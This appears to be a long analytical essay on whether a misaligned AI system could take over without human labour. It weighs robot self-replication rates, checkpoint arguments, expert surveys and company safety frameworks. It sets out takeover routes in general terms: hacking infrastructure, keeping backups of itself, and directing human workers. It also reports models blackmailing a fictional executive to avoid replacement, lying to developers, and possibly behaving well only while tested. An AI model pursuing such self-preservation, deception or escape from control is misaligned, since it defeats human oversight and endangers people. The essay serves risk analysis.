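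Some people in online debates think a surviving AI system could start with as little as one remotely operated robot, a server and a roof covered in solar panels. The robot would build a second one from car parts, and the two would then build more. Critics reply that each salvaged copy would be less precise than the robot that built it, while the original wore out. A better argument for starting small is that people design supply chains to produce goods cheaply at scale, whereas machines with no customers could use slower and simpler methods, such as drawing chip patterns with an electron beam. Even so, an AI system that could wait for more robots would have little reason to take this gamble, though it might do so if it expected its developer to replace it soon.

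### The checkpoint argument

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cited AI's dependence on human labour as a reason to doubt that it would take over. Even if AI became better than people at almost any cognitive task, they argued, it would still need people until machines ran the mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres, along with the logistics that connect them. They expected this automation to take a long time and thought people could intervene at each major step.

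They also expect a superintelligence to recognise that it needs people and to preserve them, much as people need the plants that produce oxygen. This is the weaker part of their case, because people clear forests even though they need plants. An AI system that needed a workforce would have a reason to keep enough workers alive, but not to keep all eight billion people alive or to leave them in charge. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system that aims to stay switched on might try to end its dependence on people, since anyone it depends on can shut it down.

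Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the checkpoint argument formally:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
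3. At any checkpoint they encounter, people have the opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore, people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions at these points.

Swoboda and colleagues think the most promising checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence. They reject later checkpoints because, by Nick Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", including planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, win over the public, break into military networks and keep backups of itself in many places. It could also embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption.

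Richards and colleagues had granted something very close to this definition, so it is fair to use it against them. But they had granted only cognitive ability, and the dispute is about whether cognitive ability can replace miners and power station crews. Swoboda and colleagues write that a superintelligence would probably find ways to acquire resources without human assistance, but their examples show only that it could get people's help without their consent. Money from trading buys chips that people make, and a hacked power station still needs its staff.

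The reply is therefore strong against the checkpoint on weapons, because an AI system that hacks into weapons doesn't need anyone to grant it access. The reply is also fairly strong against the hope of a simple shutdown. It is weak against the checkpoint on automating the economy, because an AI system can't hack robot factories that nobody has built. We can't assume that the system could manage without those factories, since that is the capability in dispute.

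### Would people stop?

People might build the factories themselves, though. Richards and colleagues considered whether an AI system could manipulate people into building what it needs, and recommended teaching people to recognise manipulation, as companies do with fraudulent emails. People might also build factories without being manipulated, because they expect a profit. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour. If the robot did only 30% as much work and needed $1,000 of repairs a week, paying for itself would take over a year, which many companies would still accept.

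Binder expects regulation to slow automation but not stop it. If one American state banned robots, factories would move to another state, and if the United States banned them, China could gain a much larger industrial base. This is a good argument against relying on any single government, but it is less convincing as a prediction that restraint will fail everywhere. A few companies and countries make the most advanced chips and the machines for producing them, so fewer governments would need to agree.

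Stopping is also least disruptive when the evidence of danger is weakest. If robots did 5% of a country's physical work, switching them off would be expensive and inconvenient. If they did 60%, including most of the farming and transport, switching them off could leave people hungry. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that developers would agree on when an AI system had become dangerous, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly. They note that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for in 2023. This is limited evidence about what companies would do after a serious accident, but it shows that they may not stop even when they have the opportunity.

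It may be hard to tell when an AI system could manage without human labour. Planned Obsolescence predicts a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are. The AI system would share some of this uncertainty. It could test running one mine or power station without staff, but it couldn't fully test whether the whole economy would work without people while people were still there to fix it.

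### Workers with earpieces

An AI system could run an economy before robots were able to do the physical work. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) describes a stage in which AI systems direct human workers, followed by one in which robot factories build more robot factories, and possibly a later one based on nanotechnology.

Forethought argues that AI direction of human labour could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Some of this increase could come from people who lose office jobs and take up physical work. If a third of workers already had physical jobs and all the others joined them, the physical workforce would triple. Each worker would still have to produce over three times as much for output to rise tenfold, and better instructions alone probably couldn't achieve that. The workers would also need better machines and new factories, which take time to build.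 In the biology laboratory trial, help from AI models made only a small and uncertain difference to beginners, although those models are now out of date.

Cotra and Lee agree that an AI system could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces well before robots could do everything. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more earlier, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. They disagree about how many people the system would need. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots would need only thousands of human helpers. Lee suggests tens of millions of people, because the awkward jobs are scattered around the world. For example, if a mine in Chile supplies a necessary material, someone has to be there when its machines get stuck.

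Lee's point holds even if robots do 99% of the work at every site. Keeping one person on site around the clock takes about five workers, allowing for shifts and holidays. If the system had to do this at 100,000 mines, substations, factories and depots (an invented figure), it would need 500,000 people. It could manage with fewer by sending repair crews from place to place and accepting some delays. On these assumptions, Cotra's estimate of thousands looks too low and Lee's of tens of millions looks too high.

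If half a million people could stop an AI system by refusing to work, they would have great power over it, provided they knew this and could agree to act. But they might depend on the system for food and wages, and human rulers have kept far larger workforces obedient. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still needing people for key physical tasks. The need for labour is a good reason to expect an AI system to keep some people alive until late in a takeover, but a much weaker reason to expect those people to remain in charge.

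### Machines that build machines

Once robots could do the remaining jobs, the number of human workers would no longer limit how many robots could be built. Forethought estimates that robot factories using current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year if AI did all the cognitive work.

Binder reaches a similar figure by a different method. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from the others. He replaces the workers with robots and computer chips and calculates the fastest rate at which all 402 industries in the tables could grow together. In the simplest case, with only one kind of machine, the stock after a year is K × (1 + b − w), where K is the present stock, b is the number of new machines each machine helps to produce in a year, and w is the share that wears out. The stock doubles in a year if each machine helps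 to produce 1.1 new ones and 10% wear out.

Binder finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years if he includes construction delays. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. He argues that today's economy grows much more slowly mainly because extra factories would have no one to staff them, so it consumes about four-fifths of its output rather than reinvesting it.

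*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the analysis behind Binder's estimate, reports that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder's estimate is higher largely because he assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do. He argues that such an AI could also operate robots well enough to replace physical workers. Someone who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented, correctly, that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The tables can show how fast a fully automated economy might grow, but not when, or whether, anyone could automate the last few jobs.

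Binder replies that a few jobs that can't be automated would matter less than one might think. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is a good answer for an economy that includes people, but it doesn't help an AI system that has killed them, because a single job that no robot can do may be enough to stop the chip factories.

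Lee expects the practical problems to take much longer to solve than the tables suggest. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunches and seemed to work well. The company that makes them has since grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, reliability and thin profits held them back. He also worries about humanoid robots that have to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out.

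Nanotechnology could make growth much faster. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for an economy that doubles every week. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* points out that fruit flies can double their biomass in one to three days. Flies show that fast copying is physically possible, but they live on food made by other organisms, and they don't manufacture computers. Nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials in this way.

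### From 5 million robots to a billion

If the world had 5 million usable robots and an AI system needed 1 billion, the number would have to grow 200-fold, or double about 7.6 times. Five million is a generous starting point, because it is roughly the number of industrial robots now in factories, and most of those are fixed arms. The table also shows a start from 50,000, which is closer to the number of humanoids.

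| Doubling time | From 5 million to 1 billion | From 50,000 to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| One year | 7.6 years | 14.3 years |
| Three years | 23 years | 43 years |

The wait depends more on the doubling time than on the starting number of robots. Starting with a hundredth as many robots roughly doubles the wait, while lengthening the doubling time from three months to three years makes it 12 times as long.

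A doubling time of three years is close to the recent trend. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, found that yearly production of five kinds of robots had an average doubling time of about three years. Production of humanoid robots doubled every six months, but from a very small base. A one-year doubling time matches the estimates from Forethought and Binder. Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold in a year. American synthetic rubber production in the Second World War, the fastest wartime case in Denain and Rivière's comparison, grew less than fivefold a year.

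Factories are an early limit on robot production. Denain and Rivière estimate that, with unlimited money, a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant in the United States takes six to ten months. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of an interview, Kokotajlo expects superintelligent systems to create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories. Car plants make about 90 million vehicles a year, and Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory can make nearly as many humanoids as cars in the same space. Converting every car plant might therefore yield 80 million humanoids a year, up from the 16,000 they estimate for 2025. At that rate, making a billion would still take over 12 years. A faster increase would require the new robots to build more factories.

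Manufacturers could run out of parts before the factories were ready. A humanoid's joints need reducers, gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. A basic humanoid uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. Doubling from 500 million robots to a billion in one year would take about 1,000 times as many planetary reducers. Denain and Rivière think that if a huge rise in demand began at the end of 2027, production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030. They assume that ordinary human managers are in charge, and they mostly leave out the effect of robots building robots, so a very capable AI system might do better.

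Raw materials are less of a problem at this scale. If each robot weighed 60 kilograms, a billion would weigh 60 million tonnes, about 3% of the steel the world makes in a year. Rarer metals could be harder to get. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces, though people would use less of them as prices rose. Responding to worries about materials in general, Binder argues that mining is only about 1% of economic output, so even large cost increases would slow growth only a little.

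Energy is a more serious limit. Suppose each robot used 500 watts on average and the chips controlling it used another 1,000. A billion robots would then need 1,500 gigawatts, over 40% of the world's present average electricity supply, before counting the factories that made them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Making solar panels also uses energy. If a panel takes a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it, a system that put all its solar power into making more panels would need at least eight months to double.

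Permits can delay mines, power lines and factories for years. People choose this delay, unlike a shortage of gears, so it is also a checkpoint. A government could keep it because of worries about AI, or remove it because a rival country was building faster.

An AI system might not need a billion robots, because machines that no longer had to feed, house or teach anyone would have much less work to do. Meeting Bengio and colleagues' condition that robots be as common as people would take three more doublings, from 1 billion to 8 billion. Cotra, however, thinks millions of bodies could sustain a reasonably large AI population. On that view, 5 million robots might already be enough if they could do every necessary job, and their skill and durability would matter more than the number of doublings.

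A shorter doubling time also makes the checkpoints less useful. If a government waited until there were 100 million robots before deciding whether to stop, it would have ten years before there were a billion at the slowest rate in the table, a little over three years at the middle rate, and ten months at the fastest. For comparison, the European Union took about three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law.

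## How do experts and institutions rate the two channels?

Expert panels, governments and AI companies mostly agree that AI-assisted hacking is a serious danger. They are more divided about manipulation, and few rate the danger from robots at all. Most of their judgements concern people who misuse AI, which makes them only indirect evidence about misaligned systems.

### The International AI Safety Report

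The broadest official review is the second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It covers evidence from before December 2025 and does not recommend policies. It lists manipulation and cyberattacks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions.

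| Risk | What the evidence supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | In experiments, AI systems often change beliefs at least as well as non-expert people do | How well this works in real life, where there is little sign of widespread or effective use |
| Cyberattack | Criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in their operations | Whether AI has made attacks larger or more severe overall |
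| Loss of control | Models show early signs of the relevant abilities in laboratory tests | Whether those abilities will ever be enough, on which experts disagree widely |

Bengio and colleagues think manipulation may be harder outside the laboratory, where people are harder to reach, hear competing views and have more to lose by changing their minds. But one experiment they cite resembles the water works more than the political trials do. In it, 108 people spent half an hour on realistic problems with 40,000-word documents and could earn money. The AI system's sabotage, which didn't depend on winning them over to a view, raised their error rate by 40 percentage points.

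They also found only limited evidence that education protects people from manipulation, and people who know a lot about AI are just as easily deceived. This weakens the case for Richards and colleagues' proposal to train people to recognise manipulation.

The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger, but most of it shows that attackers use AI. AI may have increased the number of attacks, or defenders may simply have detected more of them. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long attacks and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous one in the real world. Part of this is now out of date, since models have completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

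They define "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities.

Bengio and colleagues' partial list of relevant capabilities includes persuasion, deception and working out what people believe, but not operating robots or industrial equipment. They discuss machines under deployment, where the danger depends partly on whether people connect the system to something like an energy grid. This makes sense for a plant that hands its controls to an AI system, but it fits less well when the system breaks in, because its hacking skill then determines what it can reach. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks detailed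 threat modelling, meaning step-by-step analysis of how the harm would happen. Without it, experts can only guess how much each channel contributes.

### What AI researchers worry about

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. PYMNTS reports in *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* that the 2023 survey had a sample of 2,778 authors who had presented at top AI conferences. About 15% of the people invited replied. The survey asked how much concern, from none to extreme, each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years.

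The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of large-scale public opinion ranked second at 79%, ahead of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%). The scenario of a powerful AI system with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe was not in the top five.

The human channel seems to rate higher here, though the list had no separate entry for an attack on power or water systems. Respondents could also choose "extreme" either because they thought a scenario was likely or because they thought it would be terrible. Deepfakes were already common in 2023, so they probably scored high in large part because respondents considered them likely.

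AI Impacts also asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) quotes this wording and reports how 241 language models answered the same question. According to the paper, the models' answers probably reflect published polls, so they aren't independent estimates.

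The researchers' latest answers date from December 2024, although AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the average was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from a median of 5% in 2023. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. It thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

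With a response rate that low, the result depends heavily on who chose to answer. If the people who didn't respond would have averaged 5%, the average for everyone invited would be about 6% instead of 18%. They could also have been more worried than those who did respond.

The wording of a question also affects the estimates. In 2023, one group of respondents gave a median 5% chance that AI advances in general would cause extinction or disempowerment. Another group gave a median 10% chance that human inability to control AI would cause it. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause such a catastrophe, yet it got the higher estimate, which resembles the forecasters' mistake about the invasion of Poland. If a survey asked separately about hacking, robots, bribery and persuasion, the answers might well add up to more than the total risk.

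### A panel that rated 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to rating the routes separately. They asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025. Between rounds, participants could see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and revise their own. The researchers could track 826 of the people they invited, and 163 of those (20%) completed the survey.

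The experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, they estimated a 21.0% chance for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.8% for false information, assuming that organisations and governments took no further AI-specific precautions.

These categories don't match the two channels. "False information" covers falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, and deliberate influence campaigns have their own category. "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines hacking with autonomous and biological weapons, and it covers only cases where a person misuses AI. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for "dangerous capabilities", which can do harm through a misaligned system as well as through misuse. But that category includes persuasion and political strategy as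 well as hacking, so it covers both channels.

The experts also named the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, while 22.1% chose disinformation and influence. On a panel this size, that is a difference of only 10 to 13 people, which could easily be chance. The ratings of vulnerable sectors are also inconclusive. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable, but the survey grouped power and water companies with shops and warehouses.

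The catastrophe estimates are much higher than those from forecasting tournaments, which ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues note that one of those tournaments used a stricter threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in their study but would fall far short of a takeover. They also note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

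Neither AI Impacts nor Saeri and colleagues asked experts to compare the two channels directly. It would be more useful to ask experts to suppose that a misaligned system has caused a disaster, and then to say whether people or machines carried out the decisive acts. That would separate their views on the channels from the much larger disagreement over whether such a disaster will happen.

### What rules and company policies test for

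The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers both channels. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyber offence includes attacks on critical infrastructure. Harmful manipulation includes targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so it would cover a campaign to swing an election or an attempt to mislead a minister.

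The code also gives developers a longer list of capabilities to consider when they look for further risks, including the ability to control physical systems. This is the closest the code comes to a rule about robots, but it doesn't set a level of robot control at which developers must act.

AI companies have treated persuasion differently. OpenAI tracked it alongside cybersecurity in its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, and later rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework but kept cybersecurity. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

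By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The framework also has thresholds for cyberattacks and, more tentatively, for reasoning that could let a model undermine human control.

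In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but did not think the capability was well enough understood to include. The company has since rewritten the policy, and the February 2026 version covers sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. This threshold could apply to either channel because it does not specify how the system would carry out the sabotage.

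None of the three companies' 2025 frameworks had a threshold for controlling robots, even though Google DeepMind develops models for robots. Most robots that a model could have controlled in 2025 were either fixed to a factory floor or too clumsy to do much, though a robot-control test would have been easy to justify as a precaution.

### Reading a threshold

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about persuasion within six months of each other, though they had much the same published research. So a risk's place in a policy can't depend only on how likely the evidence makes it. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to undo. A slow change in public opinion could fail the last criterion even if it did great damage.

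Hacking is much easier to measure than persuasion or robot control. A model either takes over a simulated network or it doesn't, and a developer can test the next model on the same network. Persuasion results vary with the topic and the listener, and researchers can't ethically test the most serious requests. Robot control is hard to measure because the score depends as much on the robot as on the model.

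A company may also leave out a risk because others already regulate it. The AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems and has separate rules for AI used as a safety component in water, gas and electricity supply. Robots have to meet machinery safety laws, and cars need approval before they go on the road. However, these laws mainly deal with faulty products. A certificate that a robot arm stops when someone enters its cage is little evidence of what happens when a hacked or misaligned AI system sends the arm valid commands.

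Crossing a threshold is also weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic both added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 without definitive evidence that their models had reached the relevant level, because they couldn't rule it out. That caution was reasonable, but it means that added safeguards can reflect the limits of a company's tests as much as the abilities of its model.

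### How good is the evidence for misaligned power-seeking?

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, called the evidence that misaligned AI systems will seek power "concerning but inconclusive". The evidence is strongest for specification gaming, in which a system achieves the goal as written but not the one its designers intended. For example, OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The AI drove the boat in circles, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race.

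Hadshar explains that a flaw in a system's goals, like the one that sent the boat in circles, could lead to a catastrophe only if it was subtle enough for people to deploy the system somewhere important and then made the system behave very differently from what they intended. She found strong theoretical arguments that such systems would seek power but no public example of one doing so. She concluded that it was hard to be very confident either that the danger was large or that it didn't exist.

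She interviewed six researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk, and no sceptics. Even so, most considered the evidence at least somewhat speculative or uncertain. One said the best objection came from people who pointed out that the evidence was weaker than what governments normally use to judge expensive policies. Several said experiments accounted for only a small part of their concern.

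In experiments since 2023, models have blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid replacement, and Mythos 5 lied to real software developers. Hadshar could not cite anything this direct, so the evidence is clearly stronger now. But neither case shows a system seeking lasting power for a goal of its own, and the evidence on that point still seems inconclusive.

Kapoor and Narayanan make a broader case for doubt in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that people can limit an AI system's power to change its surroundings even as its abilities improve. They think companies are unlikely to give a system control of anything important until it has proved reliable in less important work, so one that pursued absurd goals would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a power station.

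This argument is strongest for control that people grant deliberately, because plant owners have commercial reasons to be careful. It is weaker against a system that breaks in or gets an employee to hand over a password. It also assumes that good behaviour in minor jobs predicts good behaviour in major ones. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so a system with hidden goals might pass every trial and misbehave only after people give it a major job.
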